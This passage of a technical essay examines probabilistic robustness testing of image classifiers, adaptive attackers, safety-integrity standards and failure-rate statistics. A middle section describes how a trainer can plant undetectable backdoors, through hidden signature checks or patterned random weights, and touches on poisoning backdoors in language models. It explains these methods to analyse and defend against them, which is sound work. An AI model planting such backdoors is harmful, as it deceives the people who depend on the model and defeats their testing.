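1. A small neural network reads the classifier's internal features for an image, and the true label, and outputs the settings of a Gaussian mixture, a distribution made of K bell-shaped clusters.
2. The program draws a few hundred numbers or fewer from the mixture, enlarges them to the size of the image by smooth interpolation, and squeezes the result so that no pixel changes by more than ε.
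3. It runs the fixed classifier on the perturbed image and adjusts the small network to reduce the lead of the true class.
4. After 50 passes through the training images, it draws fresh perturbations for the test images and counts how often the label stays correct.

The search produces one of four kinds of distribution, depending on the small network's inputs. The results below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with K = 7, as a share of correct predictions.

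| Perturbations | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99.71% | 99.30% | 97.26% |
| Learned, the same for every image | 97.51% | 91.10% | 73.25% |
| Learned, depends on the label | 95.57% | 86.51% | 64.88% |
| Learned, depends on the image | 98.67% | 95.01% | 84.17% |
| Learned, depends on both | 96.77% | 90.98% | 76.27% |
| PGD attack | 34.91% | 6.33% | 0.05% |

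At the usual radius of 8/255, uniform noise changes 0.7% of correct predictions and the label-dependent distribution changes 13.5%, about 19 times as many. So a tester can't assume that uniform noise is typical of the changes a radius permits. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested the version that depends on both, using 12 combinations of network and dataset at 16/255. In every combination, the result was lower than those for uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise and higher than those for attacks.

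They present the measure as an answer to the question "how robust can the model be at least?", but each figure in the table is only an upper bound on that minimum. As with adversarial examples, a better search might find a distribution under which the model is less robust.

The table shows that the search did not always find the least favourable distribution. Wang, Zhang and colleagues prove that the least favourable image-dependent distribution must reduce robustness at least as much as the least favourable fixed one, because a distribution that may depend on the image can also be the same for every image. Yet their image-dependent estimate at 16/255 is 11 points higher than the fixed one. They also write that stronger dependence consistently gives lower values, which their results contradict. When they left out the enlargement step and let the mixture control every pixel, the label-dependent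 figure fell from 64.88% to 36.92%. They kept this version out of the main results because it takes much more computation and its training is unstable. They acknowledge in an appendix that a mixture with a limited number of clusters is generally less conservative than the ideal measure.

Natural disturbances can also do more damage. Mild motion blur left 73.65% of the network's correct predictions intact, below the 76.29% in the main results. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, the same design kept 33.78% under blur and 53.20% under the learned distribution. Blur can change pixels near a sharp edge by far more than 16 levels, so these results don't contradict the theory. But they show that the estimate isn't a lower bound for real-world conditions. It is better used as a stress test that can expose weaknesses missed by tests with independent noise.

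### An attacker who picks the perturbation

Wang, Zhang and colleagues include "unsophisticated random attacks" among the perturbations they have in mind. Against an attacker who can only guess, a failure probability does measure security. If each random try succeeds with probability p(x), the expected number of tries until the first success is

1/p(x).

For the linear classifier with a margin of 0.1, this is about 60 million tries. If a service limited each user to a thousand requests a day, such an attacker would need about 160 years.

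Few attackers need to guess, though. An attacker who can see the classifier's score can work out every weight in 3,073 queries by changing each of the 3,072 numbers in turn, and can then calculate the worst perturbation. An attacker who already has the weights can find the same perturbation by computing one gradient.

The same contrast appears in PRBench. At a radius of 0.03, random uniform noise changed 2.36% of the ordinary network's correct predictions. An image with that failure probability would take about 42 random tries on average to change its prediction, and many images have a much lower failure probability and would take far more. A PGD attack with ten gradient steps left only 0.01% of the test images correctly classified.

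Also, 1/p(x) is only the average number of tries needed for the first success on one input. Once an attacker has found a perturbation that works, using it again takes one try. An attacker who can choose among inputs will pick the most fragile one, so an average over D is a poor measure of how difficult the attack is.

### Failures that somebody planted

An attacker who trains the network can do even better. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company returns an accurate classifier with a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the decision by slightly altering the application. The bank would not find the backdoor by testing the classifier on random applications. The company could then sell applicants a service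 that adjusts the last digits of the requested amount so that the bank approves the loan.

Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can forge one in a reasonable time without the secret key. The trainer adds a signature check that runs alongside the classifier and treats most of the input as the message and a small part as the signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's output.

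In a CIFAR-10 photograph, the trainer could store a 512-bit signature in the last bits of 512 of the 3,072 colour values. This would change no value by more than one level, an eighth of the usual radius, so every photograph would have an adversarial example. If a random string of bits passes the signature check with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, the planted failures add about 10⁻⁷⁷ to p(x), and no feasible amount of random testing will find one. The tester's upper limit on p(x) still holds, because the planted failures are so rare under r.

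Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm, random testing included, can query the two classifiers and find even one input on which the backdoored one differs from the original. They also prove that seeing other people's altered applications doesn't help anyone forge a new one. The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist. Most modern cryptography depends on this unproven assumption.

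Someone who reads the weights might notice the signature check, since the construction does not hide it. A second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer of cosine units whose weights the training algorithm draws at random and never adjusts. The trainer follows the algorithm but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a secret pattern. Adding the secret key to any input then flips the sign of every hidden unit, which flips the label. Finding the pattern would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. A similar construction for one-layer ReLU networks relies on the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

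This second result is narrower because it applies only to networks with a random hidden layer, while developers normally adjust all the weights by gradient descent. The key is also the same for every input, so one leaked example lets anyone use the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. They also prove that any network can be rewritten, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged, which means signature backdoors can survive further training.

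"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" concludes that such backdoors are a significant roadblock to certifying adversarial robustness. For any training method that produces perfectly robust classifiers, there is a backdoored classifier that has an adversarial example for every input, but that no efficient test of behaviour can distinguish from a robust one. Querying an arbitrary network therefore can't certify that it is robust. A sound verifier that reads the weights is still reliable, because it can't certify robustness at an input that has an adversarial example within the radius, whether or not an attacker planted it. It would return "undecided" or run out of time, as it often does for networks without backdoors. A buyer could therefore insist on a network that a verifier can certify, and accept lower accuracy.

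Randomized smoothing also works on a network from an untrusted source, because its guarantee for the majority vote holds for any base classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a version that averages the classifier's output over noisy copies of the input. It neutralises backdoors whose perturbations are much smaller than the noise, but a trainer who knows how much noise the buyer will add can design a backdoor that uses larger perturbations and survives. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a buyer can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. If the true answers follow a linear rule, the buyer can query the model at x + z and at z, where z is random, and subtract the second answer from the first to get the answer at x. Neither query looks like the attacker's input, so neither sets off the backdoor. Such methods require the true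 labels to have a known structure, and no suitable structure is known for labelling photographs.

Attackers who can only tamper with the training data have less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training can teach the model which inputs set off the backdoor, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognize those inputs too. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked. The defender still has to obtain examples of the trigger, which may be the hardest part. The result also doesn't cover trainers who tamper with the weights or the random numbers, as in the constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues.

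### Safety against accidents, security against attackers

Many systems have no such attacker. Nobody gains by fooling a camera that sorts peaches, and sensor noise isn't chosen to match the signs of the model's 3,072 weights. Zhao argues on these grounds that worst-case evaluation is often unnecessary in benign environments. He links adversarial robustness to security, and probabilistic robustness to safety and reliability, where keeping the risk below an acceptable threshold is enough.

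The division makes sense for the peach sorter, but it separates failures by cause, which may not matter to the people harmed. A car that misreads a stop sign is equally dangerous whether the sign is covered in mud or in stickers designed to fool the car. The bank's loan classifier receives typing errors from honest applicants and altered applications from dishonest ones, and a public chatbot gets both clumsy and malicious prompts. For these systems, a safety claim that leaves out attackers covers only part of the danger.

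Suppose a share q of inputs comes from attackers who can find any adversarial example within the radius. The overall failure rate is then at most

(1 − q) · (average failure probability under noise) + q · (share of inputs with an adversarial example).

In PRBench's results, a company's best choice of network depends heavily on q. The ordinary network was right on 92.6% of all test images under uniform noise at radius 0.03 and on none under AutoAttack. The adversarially trained network was right on 83.5% under noise and 46.3% under attack. The ordinary network makes fewer mistakes overall unless attackers supply more than about 16% of the inputs. If they supply 1%, the adversarially trained network is the better choice only if a mistake caused by an attacker does at least about 19 times as much harm as an ordinary one.

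That calculation treats q as fixed. But unlike noise, attacks become more common when a network is vulnerable to them, because an attack that always works attracts more attackers. A company that measured q before anyone published the attack would badly underestimate its value afterward. This is the main reason to use worst-case measures in security, where nobody can supply a trustworthy distribution.

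When some inputs come from an attacker, lowering an already small failure probability under noise can also do little to reduce total failures. Suppose that probability is one in a million, half of all inputs have an adversarial example, and one input in 10,000 comes from an attacker. Attacks then cause failures at a rate of 5 in 100,000, fifty times the rate from noise. Reducing the failure probability under noise to one in a billion would lower the total failure rate by only 2%, while halving the share of inputs with an adversarial example would cut it nearly in half.

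## Can a failure probability support a safety claim?

Safety engineers already state safety as a probability. They use the probability of failure per demand for equipment that runs only when triggered, such as the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear plant, and failures per hour for equipment that runs all the time, such as flight controls. A neural network's failure probability can help estimate either figure, but only with several further assumptions.

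### Targets in industry and aviation

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Engineers who follow it assign each safety function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). The last two columns of the table give the failure-free record that supports each level at 95% confidence. They come from an annex to the standard, which Daniels and Tudor (2022) reproduce in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

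| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free demands | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300 | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3,000 | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30,000 | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300,000 | 3 billion |

These records follow the 3/n rule, applied to the strict end of each range.

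In an example from an IEC overview (2022), an accident would kill one person about every ten years without protection. A SIL 1 function that cuts the risk 80-fold reduces that to one death in about 800 years. The level applies to the whole safety function, such as opening a valve when a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, and not to any one part. A neural network can therefore be part of a SIL 2 function, but the network's failure probability alone doesn't determine the function's level.

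Aviation is stricter, with guidelines that depend on the harm a failure would do. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) says that a failure that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, should have an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less, though a calculated 3 × 10⁻⁹ may still pass. The guideline is about 10⁻⁷ for a failure that could kill or seriously injure a few people, and 10⁻⁵ for one that significantly reduces safety margins. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the strictest figure as the result of allowing one accident per 10 million hours and dividing that among about a hundred failures that could each cause one.

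The FAA doesn't accept a low failure probability alone as sufficient evidence that an aircraft system is safe. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable. The agency also generally considers a purely quantitative analysis insufficient for failures that must have a probability of about 10⁻⁹ or less per flight hour, because such an analysis is uncertain.

### Why aircraft software has no failure rate

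The 10⁻⁹ figure applies to failures of aircraft systems, but the FAA accepts a different kind of evidence for the software in those systems. Testers can't exhaustively test a complex system, because they can't list all its states or run that many tests. The applicant may instead use development assurance, a process of writing requirements, checking that they are complete and correct, and verifying that the design meets them. The process has to be more rigorous when the possible consequences of a failure are worse.

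The FAA recognises the software standard DO-178, whose current version is DO-178C. Daniels and Tudor quote its warning that developing software to one of its levels "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". The standard also offers no guidance on predicting failure rates from development data, on the grounds that the available methods did not give trustworthy results. Zhao lists DO-178C and IEC 61508 among standards that define reliability metrics and acceptable risk thresholds, but the quoted text contradicts this for DO-178C.

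A developer who reports a very low failure probability for a neural network is therefore offering evidence that DO-178C doesn't require. The developer would also struggle to supply the required evidence, because nobody can write complete requirements for recognising a pedestrian in terms of pixels, and a reviewer can't trace a requirement to particular weights.

### From one photograph to a collision

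The most detailed attempt to carry robustness evidence up to a whole system comes from Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They divide the input space into small cells and estimate two numbers for each one. The first is the failure probability inside the cell, measured against the true label. The second is the cell's share of the operational profile, the distribution of inputs that the system meets in use. The probability of misclassifying the next input is then

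λ = Σ (share of use in cell i) × (failure probability in cell i).

This is average probabilistic robustness subtracted from one, with the operational profile as D.

They then connect λ to accidents with two older engineering methods. In a hazard and operability study, a team of experts uses prompts such as "too late" or "wrong value" to identify how each part could fail. In a fault tree, the team combines these faults with AND and OR gates to calculate the probability of an accident. For a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables, one branch of the tree shows how misclassifying an object can lead the vehicle to fail to keep a safe distance from the equipment.

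Their case study sets no numerical target for accidents. They suggest basing one on the record of human divers and remote operators, but note that such data may be lacking. The rest of this example therefore uses invented numbers. Suppose the vehicle classifies one image on each approach to an object, and a tester has averaged the failure probabilities of images taken in three conditions.

| Condition | Share of approaches | Average failure probability | Contribution |
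|---|---|---|---|
| Clear water | 90% | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| Murky water | 9.9% | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| Growth on the lens | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| All approaches | 100% | | 0.0008 |

In the profile, lens growth affects one approach in a thousand but accounts for more than 60% of the failures. If it actually affects one in a hundred, the total failure probability rises from 0.0008 to 0.0053. An error in the profile can therefore make the total wrong by a factor of almost seven, even if every failure probability in the table is exact.

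Mistaking a gas tank for a barrel may delay the operator, but mistaking it for open water can cause a collision. If a quarter of the errors are dangerous, the probability of a dangerous error is 0.0002 per approach. That share must be measured separately, because robustness scores count all wrong labels equally. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* defines failure to include malfunction and unintended function as well as loss of function. A classifier that confidently gives the wrong answer is malfunctioning, which can be worse than giving no answer.

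A safety claim also depends on the rest of the system. A separate sonar alarm fails on 1% of approaches. If it fails independently of the classifier, the probability that both fail is 0.0002 × 0.01, or 2 × 10⁻⁶ per approach. At one approach an hour, this is within the SIL 1 range. But when there is growth on the lens, there may also be growth on the sonar. If the alarm fails on half of the approaches with lens growth, and still on 1% overall, the probability that both fail rises to about 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is about 32 times as high and above every SIL range.

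Redundancy is the usual way to reach a low failure rate with imperfect parts, so the assumption that failures are independent is especially important. Daniels and Tudor describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson (1986) in which separate teams wrote programs to the same specification. Each program was very reliable, but they failed together substantially more often than expected. Hatton later calculated from the same data that a majority vote among three programs was five to nine times as reliable as one program, far less than if the programs had failed independently. Two networks trained on the same photographs could also fail on the same inputs.

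### How far the estimate can be trusted

Dong and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their method, including that all inputs in a cell have the same true label, that the collected data follow the operational profile, and that the estimates for different cells are independent. They concede that independence is hard to justify and that training data often don't match the profile, because developers collect similar numbers of examples for each class.

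In their main example, each input is a point in a square and the network predicts which of two classes it belongs to. With 62,500 cells, they estimated a misclassification probability of 0.489%, with an upper limit of 0.490% at 97.5% confidence. The same network misclassified 1.8% of the test points, nearly four times the estimated rate.

The paper's low failure rates inside the cells are more likely due to missed errors in empty cells than to the robustness it infers from them. When a cell contains no labelled data, the method uses the network's own most common prediction there as the true label. If the network is wrong throughout such a cell, the method estimates a failure probability of zero. If the test points follow the operational profile, the test error estimates λ directly, with fewer assumptions.

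The upper limit also looks too low. The published variance is 0.000004, so the standard deviation is 0.002, and the paper's formula would give an upper limit of about 0.88%. The variance column may contain standard deviations instead. Even 0.88% is less than half the measured error.

Photographs have far too many cells to check them all, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers with a second network, estimate the operational profile from the compressed images, and check a random sample of cells. They treat the errors in the profile and in each cell's failure probability as negligible. This is a large assumption, because a small error in the profile can matter a lot, as the lens example shows.

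### A small probability over many uses

If each use of a system fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one failure in N uses is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a model fails with probability p = 10⁻⁶ on each use, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is 63%, and the expected number of failures is one. A popular chatbot can receive a million prompts in a day. To keep the chance of any failure below 1% over that many uses, p must be at most about 10⁻⁸.

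Because the tester knows only an upper limit on p, the test must be much larger than the planned use. Suppose a company wants to be 95% confident that a million uses have at least a 95% chance of passing without a failure. Then p must be at most 5.1 × 10⁻⁸, and by the 3/n rule this takes about 58 million test runs without a failure. Any large number of planned uses requires the same ratio of about 58 failure-free test runs per use.

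The same arithmetic explains why aviation needs such small failure rates. If 2,000 aircraft of one type each fly 50,000 hours, the fleet flies 100 million hours in total. A failure with a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a 10% chance of happening at least once in that time. At 10⁻⁶ per hour, it would happen about 100 times.

A model in continuous use needs an even smaller failure probability per run. A camera that classifies ten images a second makes 36,000 predictions an hour. If any one error could cause a catastrophe, keeping the rate of catastrophic failures to 10⁻⁹ per hour would require a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image.

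The formula is right only when each use is an independent draw from D and r, and independence can fail here too. Growth on the lens persists from one approach to the next, so the failures in the underwater example would cluster in a few missions. Clustering doesn't change the expected number of failures, but it makes both failure-free missions and missions with many failures more likely.

### What testing alone cannot show

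Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With a thousand copies running in parallel, it would take about 340 years. Daniels and Tudor cite Butler and Finelli (1993) on the enormous number of hours such tests require. They also report that Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion, that such tests cannot confirm that software has achieved ultra-high dependability where it is required.

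The limit is also severe for neural networks, even though a computer can run an image classifier much faster than an aircraft can fly. A claim about how the classifier will perform in use requires independent inputs from the operational profile rather than noisy copies of one photograph. A camera that recorded a new, unrelated scene every second would take 95 years to record 3 billion of them. More computing power can generate more perturbations of a recorded scene but no new real scenes, and a simulator's scenes are only as realistic as its design.

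Testers also have to start again whenever the software changes. Daniels and Tudor stress that a record of failure-free operation applies only to the tested version, on the same hardware and with the same operational profile. If 10,000 hours of testing reveal ten failures and the developers fix them, the repaired version has no known defects but also no failure-free record. Retraining changes most of a network's weights, so a retrained network also starts without a record.

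Two of their examples show how a good record can mislead. A program whose counter overflows after 65,535 runs works perfectly until then and fails on the next run. A program that mishandles 29 February, started on 1 March 2016, would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure before failing on 29 February 2020. The overflow example doesn't apply to an image classifier that keeps nothing in memory between images, but it could apply to a chatbot that keeps a long conversation, or to the software around the network. The leap-day program fails because the test period didn't represent later use, which is an error in D.

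### What prior evidence can add

Besides test results, an assessor may know that the developers followed a strict process or that an earlier version worked well for years. Bayesian methods turn such evidence into a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p before testing, and update it with the test results.

The choice of prior can determine the answer. If the prior makes all values of the failure probability p equally likely, then after n clean runs the probability that the next n runs will also be clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which approaches one half as n grows. A more optimistic prior gives a higher probability, but the assessor may have no grounds for choosing that exact prior.

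Conservative Bayesian inference avoids choosing a shape. Dong and colleagues cite early work on it by Bishop and colleagues (2011). In one version, the assessor makes a single statement, for instance "I am 90% sure that p is at most p₀", and wants to support a weaker claim that p is at most p₁. The method considers every prior consistent with the statement and reports the least favourable result. In the worst case, the 90% sits exactly at p₀ and the other 10% just above p₁, where a bad system is most likely to survive the test. If B is the initial belief, then after n clean runs the belief that p is at most p₁ is at least

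B(1 − p₀)ⁿ / [ B(1 − p₀)ⁿ + (1 − B)(1 − p₁)ⁿ ].

If an assessor is already 90% sure that the failure probability p is at most 10⁻⁵, about 8,300 runs without a failure are enough to make them 95% sure that p is at most 10⁻⁴. Without any prior evidence, the 3/n rule requires 30,000 such runs, and its 95% confidence level describes how often the testing procedure is right, not how strongly anyone should believe the result.

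The reduction in testing matters less at very low failure rates. An assessor who is 90% sure that the system never fails, and wants to be 95% sure that p is at most 10⁻⁹, still needs about 750 million clean runs. If p₀ and p₁ are equal, testing adds nothing in the worst case, because the remaining 10% of the prior probability can lie so close to p₁ that no test can distinguish the two. Strong prior evidence can therefore reduce the testing needed for a modest claim severalfold, but a claim of an extremely low failure rate has to rest almost entirely on the prior.

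Good priors are also hard to find for neural networks, as Dong and colleagues note. They offer their own cell-by-cell estimate as a source of prior knowledge for assessing whole systems. In their example, an assessor who accepted the estimate of 0.49% would have started with confidence in a figure that the test data contradict.

### Groups that always fail

Suppose a driving system misclassifies pedestrians with an average probability of 0.1%, and wheelchair users make up 0.1% of the pedestrians it encounters. The system could have this average failure probability by always misclassifying wheelchair users and no one else.

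The developer could see from the quantile accuracy that some inputs fail, since ProbAcc(0.01) is 99.9% and not 100%. But it doesn't show which inputs fail, and the system would still meet a requirement that 99% of inputs pass.

A low overall failure probability can hide frequent failures in a small group, which can be fixed by requiring a low failure probability for each group separately. Levy and colleagues similarly scored each CIFAR-10 class separately. To show with 95% confidence that a model misclassifies at most 1% of wheelchair users, it must classify about 300 independent images of wheelchair users without an error.

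This works only for groups that somebody has thought of. For the others, the developer can bound the average failure probability over the worst 0.1% of inputs, which is CVaR applied to the inputs instead of the perturbations. This average is at most the overall average divided by 0.001, so an overall average of at most 10⁻⁵ guarantees a failure rate of at most 1% for every group that makes up 0.1% or more of the inputs. Showing that the overall average is this low takes about 300,000 clean inputs. A tester who waited for 300 wheelchair users to appear in ordinary traffic would also need about 300,000 inputs, so naming the group reduces the testing needed only if the tester can seek out its members.

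### Do worst-case certificates do better?

A proof that no perturbation within ε changes a prediction has the advantage of not depending on r. It also prevents the risk of failure from accumulating when one scene is perturbed repeatedly. If a car's camera takes a million noisy pictures of a certified scene and the noise stays within ε, none of them changes the prediction. If each picture instead had a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, at least one would probably change it.

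But the proof covers one input and one norm. A certificate in the maximum norm at 8/255 doesn't cover a shadow, rotation or dirty lens that changes any pixel by more than eight levels. To make a claim about future images, an analyst still has to estimate what share of them the verifier would certify, which requires the distribution D. That share was about 35% for the first 8/255 network in the verification competition. If a fault tree used only these certificates, the analyst would have to assume failure on the other 65%, although random noise within the same radius would cause far fewer failures.

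Dong and colleagues suggest using proofs within their method. When a verifier proves that part of a cell is safe, the tester has to assume failure only in the rest. This works well in two dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so a proof that reaches 90% of the way to the cell's edge in every direction covers only 0.9³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻¹⁴¹, of the cell's volume. The tester would still have to assume failure almost everywhere.

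Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. They point to a paradox they call "detection without distinction", the lack of clear criteria for practitioners to judge certification schemes, and the risk that users expect too much from the word "guaranteed". For example, an attacker could change a photograph of a truck until the network labels it "frog", then keep changing it until it is well inside the frog region. The verifier may then certify the altered image as robustly a frog. The certificate is correct, but it only shows that further small changes won't alter the label, not that the label is right or that nobody has tampered with the image.

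Even so, against an attacker who alters an image within the certified norm, a certificate is better evidence than a failure probability.

### Who accepts probabilistic evidence

Levy and colleagues agree with Zhao that a safety-critical system needs a low enough risk, not proof that the risk is zero. Dong and colleagues go further and argue that assurance for machine learning requires probabilistic claims, because its behaviour is so uncertain. But none of them treats a network's score as the whole argument. Zhao calls it misleading to discuss safety at the level of the model alone, since redundancy, fail-safes and human oversight also affect safety.

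Daniels and Tudor reject failure rates for software altogether. They argue that software, unlike hardware, does not wear out, corrode or vary from one copy to the next, so they would put its reliability at either 1 or 0. They acknowledge the usual reply, from Ladkin and Littlewood (2016), that the program is deterministic but the arrival of an input that makes it fail is not. That reply is convincing for an image classifier. If inputs arrive at random, the next one has a real probability of causing a failure, and a sample can bound that probability. Daniels and Tudor's stronger objections are that testers rarely know the distribution of inputs and that measuring very low failure rates takes impossibly long tests.

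Those objections matter more for claims of very low failure probability. A tester can show a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand with 3,000 independent inputs, and a moderate error in the profile might mean the true figure is 5 × 10⁻³. A claim of 10⁻⁹ needs 3 billion inputs, and an unforeseen condition that affects one input in a million could make the true rate a thousand times higher than claimed.

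IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating the software of SIL 4 systems, although the standard's own annex acknowledges that such levels are hard to demonstrate. The IEC also defines safety integrity to include software faults. In a study of 34 control-system incidents described in the IEC's overview, more than 60% of the primary causes were present before the system entered service, and specification errors alone accounted for 44%. A low failure probability gives no protection against specification errors, because testers count failures against the specification they were given.

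Dong and colleagues reported that existing safety standards could not be applied to systems with learned components and were being revised. In 2023, Levy and colleagues found no certification guidelines for aircraft systems that contain neural networks, although the European Union Aviation Safety Agency had named robustness as one of seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The FAA's 2024 circular refers applicants to guidelines for aircraft systems, software and electronic hardware, but lists none specifically for machine learning. An applicant could still propose a method based on failure probabilities, since the FAA says it will consider other ways of showing compliance.

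Some regulators judge a new system by comparison instead. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and US regulators require new medical devices to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A comparison can make the target much easier to test. If human readers miss one tumour in 50, a developer can show that a network's miss rate is no higher by testing it on about 150 independent tumour scans with no misses, or on more scans with a few misses. The scans have to be representative of the patients the hospital will see.
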